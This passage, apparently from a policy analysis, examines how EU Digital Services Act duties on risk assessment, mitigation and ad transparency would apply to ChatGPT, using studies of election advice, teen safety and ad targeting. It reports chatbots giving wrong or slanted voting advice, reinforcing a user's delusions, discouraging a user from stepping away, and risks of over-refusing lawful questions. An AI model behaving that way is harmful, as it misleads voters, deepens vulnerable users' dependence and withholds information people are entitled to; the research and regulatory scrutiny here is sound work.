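It also matters whether ChatGPT credits news reporting correctly. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes a test in which chatbots had to identify news articles and their sources. ChatGPT Search was completely right on 28 per cent of 200 queries and completely wrong on 57 per cent. The test is more than a year old, so OpenAI would need to repeat it on the current product. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI could also use its own records to compare the publishers ChatGPT reads, cites and sends visitors to.

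### Elections and public security

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the national data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent, according to the authority's *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30 per cent for the far-right PVV and 25 per cent for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA.

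Euronews (2025) reported that the authority had given ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. Because every party had the same number of profiles, good advice would have spread the recommendations much more evenly. The chatbots were poor at matching voters to parties in this test, but it did not measure how many real voters asked for such advice or followed it.

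The direction of chatbots' political slant seems to differ between countries. Danish researchers found that the chatbots they tested were centrist or left of centre, and recommended some parties far more often than others (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). In the Netherlands, the chatbots' advice favoured one party on the left and one on the right. *Polistemics* (2026), which tested three models on the 2025 German and Dutch elections, likewise found patterns that depended on the party and the language. A single EU-wide test of political bias could miss these differences.

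Plain factual errors are also common. In a study of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter. ChatGPT was wrong about one time in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

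For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 local voter guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many of the chatbots' errors came from websites that seemed to be partly written by AI. Searching the web can therefore introduce errors into ChatGPT's answers as well as correct them.

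Wrong or slanted answers do more damage if they persuade people. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which 900 people debated another person or the model GPT-4. When the model had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the debates with a clear winner. These were short debates on set topics, and a change of opinion in one may not change a vote.

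Lorente and Gardhouse cite answers that help with phishing, evading surveillance or designing biological threats as risks to public security. These risks come mainly from what the model can do, and the AI Act addresses them more directly than the DSA does.

### Health, minors and mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people.

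OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since a service of that size will have many users who were already unwell. An assessment needs to establish how ChatGPT affects their condition. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a case the New York Times investigated, in which ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and use more ketamine. This case proves that such harm is possible but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

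Under Article 34, a rare harm can still be a serious systemic risk if it is severe and irreversible and the service has a very large number of users. But much of this risk arises in long personal conversations without web search, where the duties are least certain to apply.

Ordinary health questions are closer to search queries. In connection with ChatGPT, Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that visits to health information websites had fallen by 31 per cent since June 2024. OpenAI would have to examine the same risks separately for minors, because teenagers may be less able to recognise a bad answer or a growing dependence.

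### How Google and Microsoft dealt with generated answers

The only earlier assessments of very large search engines are those of Google Search and Bing. Google and Microsoft had to complete their first assessments in August 2023, and the reports became public in late 2024. At that time, Google did not show AI Overviews, its generated summaries, in European search results. Microsoft had built a chatbot into Bing in February 2023. The chatbot relied heavily on "grounding", which means basing an answer on pages the search engine has just retrieved.

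Outside tests soon cast doubt on that safeguard. The research groups AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch questioned Bing's chatbot about the Swiss, Bavarian and Hessian elections of autumn 2023. A third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented scandals.

In March 2024 the Commission asked Google, Microsoft and several platforms how they were dealing with generative AI risks such as false answers and deepfakes. In May it sent Microsoft a legally binding demand for information about Bing's chatbot and image generator, because the company's first reply had left out material the Commission wanted.

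In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first round of reports from all the designated services. It found that the reports concentrated on what users do and contained much less about risks from the services' own design. They also included little data that outsiders could use to check the conclusions. Both faults would be worse in an assessment of ChatGPT, because the company's own model writes the answers.

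### What the Commission rejected in Temu's assessment

The Commission's clearest statement of what counts as an inadequate risk assessment is its decision of 28 May 2026 to fine the Chinese shopping platform Temu €200 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping, when it should have used specific evidence about its own service, including public reports and tests. It also seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products, and did not properly examine how its recommender systems and its payments to influencers could spread them.

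To show that Temu had underestimated the risks, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products on the platform. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities were consistent with these results. The Commission therefore compared the company's conclusions with the actual state of its service, rather than only checking whether the report covered every heading.

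By this reasoning, OpenAI could not simply observe in its assessment that language models sometimes make mistakes. It would have to test ChatGPT in the EU and address published studies such as those of the broadcasters and the Dutch authority, even if only to explain why their results no longer hold. The Commission could easily run a comparable check, since asking a chatbot a thousand questions costs much less than buying a thousand chargers.

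Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). The Commission fined it anyway, which suggests that OpenAI should not count on leniency for its first assessment. Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University told Jahangir that a marketplace must show it controls the consequences of its operations even where they "extend to other systems". Her remark was about influencers on other networks, but it also supports assessing what surrounds a designated service.

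The comparison is weaker on measurement because a charger either passes a safety test or fails it, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a political answer is slanted. The Commission would find it easier to prove that OpenAI had underestimated the risk of false voting dates than the risk of bias.

### One election, from inventory to rating

Researchers tested ChatGPT during the campaign for the Hungarian parliamentary election of April 2026, so that election can illustrate how the whole procedure might work. The example is hypothetical because the duties did not yet apply to OpenAI.

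OpenAI would first list what could go wrong. ChatGPT might give a wrong date or rule for voting, repeat a party's false claim, or recommend a party that does not fit the user's views. OpenAI would then identify possible causes. The model may have learned less from Hungarian texts than from English ones, it may answer without searching, and it may use partisan websites as sources when it does search. Its memory of a user's earlier remarks could also affect the advice.

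To estimate probability, OpenAI would need tests in Hungarian. For *Testing Political Advice in General-Purpose AI Systems* (2026), the civil liberties organisation Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini five voter profiles, each matching one party's positions in a Hungarian voting aid. It ran each profile ten times per system for each of two types of question. Marton (2026) reported in *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk* that ChatGPT identified Tisza, the opposition party that went on to win the election, in no more than one of ten attempts, although the imaginary voter agreed with the party on everything.

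ChatGPT was much better at resisting campaign falsehoods. EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes a separate test of four chatbots, in which ChatGPT repeated none of the inaccurate claims by the governing party, Fidesz, and made a mistake in only one answer about Tisza's inaccurate claims. OpenAI would therefore have to rate the two failures separately. Both tests were small, but the company could repeat them with thousands of runs.

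OpenAI would also need to know how many people ask ChatGPT about voting. *Polistemics* cites an estimate that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters used conversational AI during the British election of 2024. In Hungary, with about 8 million voters, that share would be roughly 1 million people. If each asked one question about how to vote and the American rate of 5.9 per cent applied, about 60,000 would get a potentially misleading answer. The rates used here come from other countries or cover several chatbots. OpenAI could replace them with its own data, and would be wise to do so after the Temu decision.

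Severity depends largely on whether anyone can repair the harm. A voter who misses a deadline cannot vote later, whereas other media may correct a false claim before polling day. Advice that keeps overlooking the same party is more serious than random error, because the mistakes do not cancel out. A defensible rating might look like this:

| Failure | Probability | Severity | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
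| Wrong date or rule for voting | Low to medium | High, because the voter cannot recover a lost vote | High |
| Repeating a false campaign claim | Low | Medium, because others can correct it in time | Low to medium |
| Advice that overlooks a party | High among users who ask for advice | Medium to high, depending on how many follow it | High |

Another assessor could defend different ratings. Tisza's victory would not justify lowering the last rating, because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects and a closer election might have ended differently. OpenAI would then file the prompts, answers and calculations with its records. If it planned to replace the model a few weeks before polling day, it would have good reason to run the tests again first.

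### What the AI Act covers

OpenAI must also assess systemic risks under the AI Act, which uses the term more narrowly. Article 55 of that Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed names four risks for special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

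Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. If a model is embedded in a designated service, the provider's compliance with the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model. A sound DSA assessment of how ChatGPT could manipulate voters might therefore also satisfy the part of the AI Act that deals with manipulation.

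It probably could not do so for much of the rest. The DSA's term "public security" might cover a model that helps to build a biological weapon, but loss of human control over a model fits none of the four groups well. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, and an assessment of ChatGPT provides little information about what happens in those companies' products. A recital also cannot by itself exempt anyone from a binding article.

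Complying with the AI Act does not create a presumption that OpenAI complies with the DSA. Tests that OpenAI runs on a model under the AI Act can supply evidence for its DSA risk assessment, for instance on how easily users get around the model's safeguards. But Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess a particular service and its effects in the EU, including in individual member states. ChatGPT could give Hungarian voters the wrong election date even if its underlying model had passed every test for dangerous capabilities.

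## Reducing the risks found

Article 35 of the DSA requires OpenAI to reduce the risks it has identified and rated. Its measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and fit those specific risks. OpenAI must pay particular attention to how the measures affect fundamental rights.

These conditions can conflict. If ChatGPT refused every question about elections, it would never give a wrong voting date, but it would also withhold correct dates. Google came close to this in 2024, when it restricted election questions in its chatbot Gemini. A reminder under each answer to check its accuracy does not restrict users, but it reduces the risk only if they act on it.

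### The list of possible measures

Article 35(1) lists eleven kinds of measures that a provider's response "may include, where applicable". OpenAI can choose others, but it would probably have to explain leaving out a listed measure that plainly fits a risk. The table shows the listed measures beside some of OpenAI's existing safeguards, and combines two entries about cooperation.

| Measure in Article 35(1) | What it could mean for ChatGPT | What OpenAI already has |
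|---|---|---|
| Changing the design or functioning of the service | Searching the web whenever someone asks how to vote | Reminders to take a break |
| Changing the terms and how the provider enforces them | Closing accounts that run fake campaigns | Usage policies against scams and the promotion of self-harm |
| Changing content moderation | Better filters on prompts and answers, faster handling of reports | Automated filters, a form for illegal content |
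| Testing and adapting algorithms | Testing each new model in every EU language | Published safety tests, some of them for under-18s |
| Changing advertising systems | No advertisements beside conversations about illness | No advertisements in teenagers' accounts |
| Strengthening internal processes | A team that tracks incidents and can withdraw a model | Advice from mental health experts |
| Cooperating with trusted flaggers, dispute bodies and other providers | Priority for reports from expert organisations, joining industry codes | Blocklists of child abuse material from the Internet Watch Foundation |
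| Informing users | Clear sources and specific warnings | Links to sources, a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes |
| Protecting children | Age checks, parental controls, quick access to help | Age prediction, parental alerts, a separate mode for teenagers |
| Marking deceptive generated images, audio and video | A visible label on a fake photograph | Data in image files that records their origin |

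The list fits social networks better than chatbots. Trusted flaggers, for example, have a formal role only on platforms. The last entry omits text, which is most of what ChatGPT produces, and requires "prominent markings" only on the provider's own interface. Someone who asks ChatGPT for an image already knows where it came from. A label would be more useful when ChatGPT search displays a fake photograph from another website. The AI Act separately requires providers to mark generated content, including text, in a machine-readable form.

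### Age prediction and parental controls

OpenAI's most visible work to reduce risks has been on protecting minors. Its software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the hours of use and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the safer settings, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The company introduced the system in January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU within weeks.

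Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may require a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. In Italy, it may ask for both. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or the document.

The system mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan summarises in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18 worldwide. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that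 some adults have complained of being stuck in the teenage version. OpenAI could catch more minors by making the system more cautious, but the system would then misclassify more adults as minors.

Since August 2026, accounts that OpenAI believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds have used a mode with stricter limits on sensitive content. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes controls for parents who link their account to their child's. These parents can block use at certain hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder.

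The most thorough outside test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, by an American organisation that reviews technology for families. It ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half of them before the new mode arrived. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual and romantic roleplay, but several other protections failed:

- Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for seven days and about 1,000 prompts, writing about middle school and even saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched to the teenage mode.
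- On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert.
- In nearly 2,000 prompts on teenage accounts, ChatGPT suggested a break twice. Both reminders came in single conversations of more than 150 messages, and none came in three-hour sessions spread over several chats.

OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time and some for longer, so the delay explains only part of the result. Accounts with weeks of conversations about crises did produce four alerts. Two came within an hour of the first serious message, one after three hours and one after three days.

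All the accounts were American, and adults pretending to be teenagers may not produce the same signals as real teenagers. The results still give OpenAI a reason to test these features in the EU before relying on them in its assessment, but they do not show how many families use the controls. When the new mode launched, Common Sense Media warned that parental controls on social media had not helped most families because people did not understand or adopt them.

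### Conversations about distress

In October 2025 OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. The percentages measure how often the model departed from OpenAI's own standard, not what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI also disclosed that its experts agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the answers they rated, so even a careful assessor will find some replies hard to grade.

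By then OpenAI was also routing conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI has instructed its models to take extra care when under-18s discuss self-harm or eating disorders, or ask for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret.

Common Sense Media's psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that they thought called for a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource. ChatGPT offered at least one of these in 77 per cent of cases before the teenage mode launched and in 74 per cent afterwards. The share of cases in which it named a crisis line fell from 33 to 23 per cent, while the share in which it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. For suicide and self-harm prompts, mentions of a crisis line fell from 88 to 77 per cent.

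The reviewers found much of the advice clinically sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a calorie limit to a 13-year-old with signs of an eating disorder and told her to see a doctor. But it almost stopped asking whether the user was safe. Nearly all of its replies to the crisis prompts contained a question before the launch, and only 13 per cent did afterwards. The new mode may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model now applies the limits for under-18s more consistently.

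### Election answers and marks on images

Before the European Parliament election of 2024, OpenAI made ChatGPT refer people with questions about voting to the Parliament's official website. It did the same with an official site in the United States, and counted about one million referrals in the month before the presidential election. That figure does not show how many voting questions went without a referral. The errors researchers found in 2026 suggest that referrals and web search have not solved the problem.

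OpenAI also said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 vote. In March 2025 the company relaxed its rules to allow many images of public figures. An assessment under Article 34 would have to consider whether the current rules are strict enough for a European election campaign.

Since 2024, OpenAI has used an industry standard called C2PA to attach data to its images about how they were made. This helps newsrooms and platforms that check for the data, but screenshots do not preserve it, and many social networks have removed it from uploaded files. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that a separate detection tool recognised about 98 per cent of images from its own generator, DALL-E 3, and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of images not made by AI. The tool recognised only 5 to 10 per cent of images from other companies'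 generators. Those results are for an old model, and OpenAI would need new results for its current images.

### A teenager in distress

Suppose a 15-year-old in Cork gave her age as 19 when she signed up for ChatGPT. For weeks she has been asking it late at night about diets. One evening she writes that she has fainted, and then that she no longer wants to be alive. Assume that the DSA's risk duties cover the conversation even if ChatGPT answers without searching the web.

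The measure with the fewest drawbacks is to improve ChatGPT's reply. ChatGPT should ask whether she is safe now, give an Irish crisis number, urge her to tell an adult she trusts and refuse to help her eat less. This doesn't require knowing her age, since an adult who wrote the same things would need much the same help. ChatGPT should still explain why fainting is dangerous and how doctors treat eating disorders, because she would lose useful information if it refused to discuss the subject.

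However, Common Sense Media warned that teenagers might stop reading referrals to crisis resources if ChatGPT makes them indiscriminately. It found that ChatGPT offered such resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder that did not call for them. A regulator could have clinicians sort several hundred messages into those that need a referral and those that don't. It could then send each message to ChatGPT many times, in all the EU's official languages, and count the missed referrals and the unnecessary ones. Common Sense Media uses a standard of 95 per cent for the most severe harms. If applied to all 201 of its crisis prompts, that standard would allow about 10 missed referrals. ChatGPT missed about 52.

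Recognising her age is more intrusive. OpenAI could require everyone to prove their age, but then every adult would have to share a document or a selfie, or accept the restricted version. The Commission has developed an app that confirms a person is over 18 without revealing who they are, which would reduce the loss of privacy. Predicting age requires no document from most people, but it means analysing how every user behaves. A regulator could test the prediction system with several hundred volunteer families whose members' ages it knows, and measure how many minors and adults are misclassified. This would be more reliable than asking adults to impersonate teenagers.

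An alert to her parents is the hardest measure to judge. It could save her life if they are supportive, but it could also put her in danger. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers had an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also stop confiding in ChatGPT, or open an account their parents cannot see. A regulator could easily measure how quickly alerts arrive on accounts that have been linked for long enough, but it would need evidence from families who have received them to find out whether the alerts help.

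The Commission would therefore have its strongest case if ChatGPT often failed to refer people in obvious danger to help, because such failures are easy to demonstrate and better replies would place little burden on users. The Commission would find it much harder to argue that Article 35 requires parental alerts or identity checks for everyone.

### What the Commission expects

Article 35(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on specific risks after a public consultation. It did so for elections in March 2024, and included advice for services that can generate misleading content. It recommended that they:

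- base election answers as far as possible on reliable sources, such as the electoral authorities
- make sure that quotations and references match the sources they cite
- warn users about possible errors and direct them to official information
- test the system for election risks by trying to make it fail, and keep records of the tests
- measure how accurate the answers are
- mark generated content, for example with watermarks

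The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said that a provider that departs from them must prove its own measures are equally effective. Much of the advice suits ChatGPT. For instance, checking that sources support an answer addresses the most common fault that European broadcasters found. But the guidelines set no minimum accuracy, so OpenAI would have to decide what error rate it can defend for questions about polling day.

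In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, in breach of the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which constantly rewards users with new content and can put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards inadequate because its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required time and skill from parents. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

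On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026), the features at issue were infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers a further case against TikTok about the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps showing users more of the same kind of content.

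None of these findings is final. ChatGPT has no endless feed, but it has other features that can prolong a conversation, such as offers of further help and a friendly, personal tone. When testers said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." If the Commission applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not rely on break reminders that rarely appear or controls that few parents set up. OpenAI might have to change how ChatGPT behaves by default.

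More recently, on 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about fraudulent advertisements on Instagram and Facebook. The risk had remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Among other things, the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. This suggests that OpenAI will need evidence by its second assessment that safeguards that looked adequate in the first have produced results.

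### The investigation into Grok

The investigation into Grok, which the Commission opened on 26 January 2026, is the closest case to ChatGPT so far. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse appeared on X as a result. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks, including before it introduced Grok's functions. The investigation was still open in early December, and the Commission does not appear to have published preliminary findings.

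X has published three annual risk reports, none of which mentions Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She also found that one report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If X underestimated the risk, that would help explain why its safeguards were too weak.

A decision could clarify for OpenAI what counts as a related system and which safeguards a provider must have in place before it launches a generative feature. It may be less helpful on when a lawful answer is harmful enough to require action. Grok's images were clearly illegal and spread on a public network, whereas most of the disputed risks of ChatGPT arise from lawful text that one person reads. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA when the content is so clearly illegal, it will struggle with more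 contested harms.

### Does the duty suppress lawful speech?

Critics of Article 35 worry that it could lead cautious companies to restrict far more than the law requires. A provider risks a fine if it does too little about a harm, but is unlikely to face one for blocking a lawful post or refusing a lawful question. Terms such as "civic discourse" are also vague, so companies may err on the side of caution. A chatbot might then refuse questions about migration, drugs or elections, or give answers too bland to be useful.

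The American government has made this a political dispute by accusing the EU of infringing free speech and targeting American companies, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* reported. In July 2025 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report calling the DSA a censorship law. The Commission replies that it applies the law to all companies alike, and it has fined Chinese ones too.

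That reply addresses the charge of bias against American companies, but not the concern about speech. The text of the law does, because it treats harm to freedom of expression as one of the systemic risks, so OpenAI has to reduce excessive blocking too. Article 35's condition on fundamental rights supports this reading, and recital 86 warns against unnecessary restrictions on the use of a service.

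The Commission's public decisions also give little support to the claim that it makes companies delete lawful opinions. It fined the marketplaces Temu and AliExpress over illegal products, and X over its advertising repository and other breaches. It has also secured commitments from Meta to make it easier to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). But these cases cannot show how much lawful speech companies block on their own initiative to avoid trouble with the regulator.

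That is harder to detect in a chatbot than on a social network. The DSA gives Facebook users a right to complain when their posts are removed, but it doesn't give users of search engines that right. OpenAI's DSA page mentions appeals against moderation decisions, but few people will appeal an evasive answer from ChatGPT, and they may not notice that it left something out.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. It already does so in some tests, and says that GPT-6 Astra improved on both over an earlier model. If the Commission asked for both figures, a company could not make its service look safer by refusing more questions.

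### Emergency measures

Article 36 gives the Commission a separate power for crises, which the DSA defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A pandemic or a war could qualify, but an ordinary election would not. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of the national coordinators. The Commission does not appear to have used this power so far.

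In a crisis, the Commission can require a provider to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, take measures against any such contribution and report on the results. These actions must be strictly necessary and can last up to three months, but may be extended by up to three more. The Commission must publish its decision.

The provider still chooses the specific measures. If ChatGPT gave dangerous advice during an epidemic, for example, the Commission could require OpenAI to deal with the problem, but OpenAI would decide whether to make ChatGPT search official health sites or to correct its answers in some other way. If the measures did not work, the Commission could, after consulting the Board, require OpenAI to reconsider them.

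## Advertising records and a search option without profiling

Article 39 of the DSA requires OpenAI to keep a public record of the advertisements in ChatGPT, and Article 38 requires it to offer search results that do not depend on profiling. Amazon unsuccessfully challenged its own designation. According to the judgment on CURIA (2025), the EU courts' website, Amazon asked the General Court to remove at least these two duties if the court would not annul the whole decision.

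### How advertisements reach a conversation

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that it would bring advertisements to 31 European countries the following week. At first, advertisers had to buy through OpenAI's sales staff, agencies or technology partners. On 31 August, the day of the designation, OpenAI opened direct buying through its online tool, Ads Manager, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

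Only people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see advertisements. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements do not appear in accounts that the company believes belong to under-18s, or in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory of the user. People on the Free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and the loss of some tools, such as image generation.

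Each advertisement appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label, the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, short text, a picture and a link. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence the answers, and that ChatGPT has no access to an advertisement unless the user shares it in the chat.

OpenAI's system chooses an advertisement by comparing the topic and intent of the conversation with the advertisement's text, the web page it links to and any "context hints" from the advertiser. If several advertisements are eligible, the system runs an auction that takes into account both their relevance and the advertisers' bids. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

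The system can also use past chats and memories in some countries, but not in the EU at first. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) describes an email to European users in which OpenAI listed only the current topic and limited information such as general location and device type. OpenAI promised to ask users to opt in before personalising advertisements.

Context hints therefore matter more in Europe than in the United States. An advertiser attaches them to an ad group, a set of advertisements with shared settings. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, says hints describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which a product may be relevant. A hotel might write "planning a weekend in Lisbon with small children". The user doesn't have to type those words, and the hint doesn't guarantee that the advertisement will appear. Some advertisers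 can also supply "negative phrases" to keep their advertisements out of certain conversations.

### What the repository must hold

The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to keep a public repository with an entry for every advertisement. Each entry must stay available while the advertisement runs and for one year after it last appears. The public must be able to search by several criteria at once, and programs must be able to retrieve the data through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to keep the information accurate and complete, and leave out personal data about the people who saw the advertisement.

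If OpenAI removes an advertisement because it seems illegal or breaks the company's rules, the repository must give the reasons for the removal but omit the advertisement's content, the advertiser and the payer. This protects the public from harmful material, but someone investigating a scam may find an entry that doesn't show what the scam was or who paid for the advertisement.

The dispute over whether the DSA covers all of ChatGPT matters less for the advertising repository. Article 39 applies to advertisements on the search engine's "online interfaces", and ChatGPT shows answers with and without a web search in the same window. OpenAI could argue that it has to record only advertisements below answers that used a search, but Article 39 does not make the duty depend on the query. OpenAI may leave out advertisements that run only in Norway, for example, because the DSA does not yet apply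 there.

### An entry for an advertisement beside back pain

Suppose a fictional French company, Dosclair, sells a foam roller for stretching. A fictional agency, Atelier Nord, buys an advertisement for it in France and Belgium in January 2027. The headline is "Ten minutes of stretching at home", and the context hints are "back pain from desk work" and "exercises for a stiff lower back". A woman in Lille asks ChatGPT what helps with the back pain she gets from sitting all day, and the advertisement appears under the answer.

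OpenAI's rules would probably allow the product. Its *Ad policies* (2026) generally prohibit healthcare advertising outside the United States but may permit ads for fitness equipment that make no medical claims.

OpenAI's rules make it less certain whether the advertisement could appear in this conversation. The help page for users rules out advertisements near "personal health", while the policies rule them out where the user has a "sensitive health condition". In April 2026, OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations where users ask for medical advice. The advertisement might therefore be allowed if the user mentions a stiff back but not a slipped disc, though OpenAI has not published a precise boundary.

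The entry might look like this:

| Information required by Article 39(2) | Entry for the foam roller | Is the requirement clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Content, product and subject matter | The headline, text and picture; Dosclair foam roller; fitness equipment | Yes |
| On whose behalf it appeared | Dosclair | Yes |
| Who paid, if someone else | Atelier Nord | Mostly, though an agency may only be passing on its client's money |
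| Period | 11 to 31 January 2027 | Yes |
| Any particular groups targeted, and the main parameters for including or excluding them | People in France and Belgium; possibly the context hints | The countries, yes; the hints are disputed |
| Commercial posts that users have declared as such | None | Yes, since this concerns platforms, for example influencers' posts |
| Number of people reached | 70,000, of whom 61,000 in France and 9,000 in Belgium | Mostly, though one person using two devices without logging in may count twice |

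Without the hints, this would look like an ordinary advertisement for sports equipment, and nobody reading the entry would learn that Dosclair had asked to reach people talking about back pain.

### The dispute over context hints

Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should have to publish the hints for each advertisement, which would show whether a company can ask for its advertisements to be shown to users who describe health symptoms or relationship problems. She expects OpenAI to reply that Article 39 requires the parameters to be published only where an advertisement is meant for "one or more particular groups of recipients", and that a hint describes a conversation rather than a group of people.

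That reply has some force, because a hint about back pain could match a patient, a physiotherapist or a novelist. But an advertiser who writes "back pain from desk work" presumably wants to reach people with that problem, and the conversation is how it finds them. Dosclair could aim at much the same people by selecting users interested in back pain, who would clearly be a group. It would be odd if the duty to disclose depended on which tool the advertiser used.

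Recital 95 of the DSA also supports disclosure. Under it, repositories should include both targeting and delivery criteria, particularly when advertisements reach people in vulnerable situations. This suggests lawmakers wanted the public to see more than a list of demographic groups.

PPC Land reports that the trade association IAB Europe includes contextual advertising without personalisation among the targeting parameters in its DSA guidelines. This is limited evidence for how to read Article 39, which refers more narrowly to groups, whereas the notices that platforms must show beside each advertisement cover whatever determines who sees it.

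Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to settle in guidelines what counts as a targeting parameter. Article 39 allows guidelines on the "structure, organisation and functionalities" of repositories, but OpenAI could object that the meaning of a targeting parameter is none of these. The Commission could still state its view in the guidelines, and a court would make the final decision.

Even full disclosure of the hints would show only where an advertiser wanted its advertisement to appear, not where it did appear. OpenAI's system also uses the advertisement's text and landing page, so it could place the foam roller beside conversations about back pain even if Dosclair had supplied no hints. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need data on the conversations' topics, which Article 39 does not clearly require OpenAI to publish.

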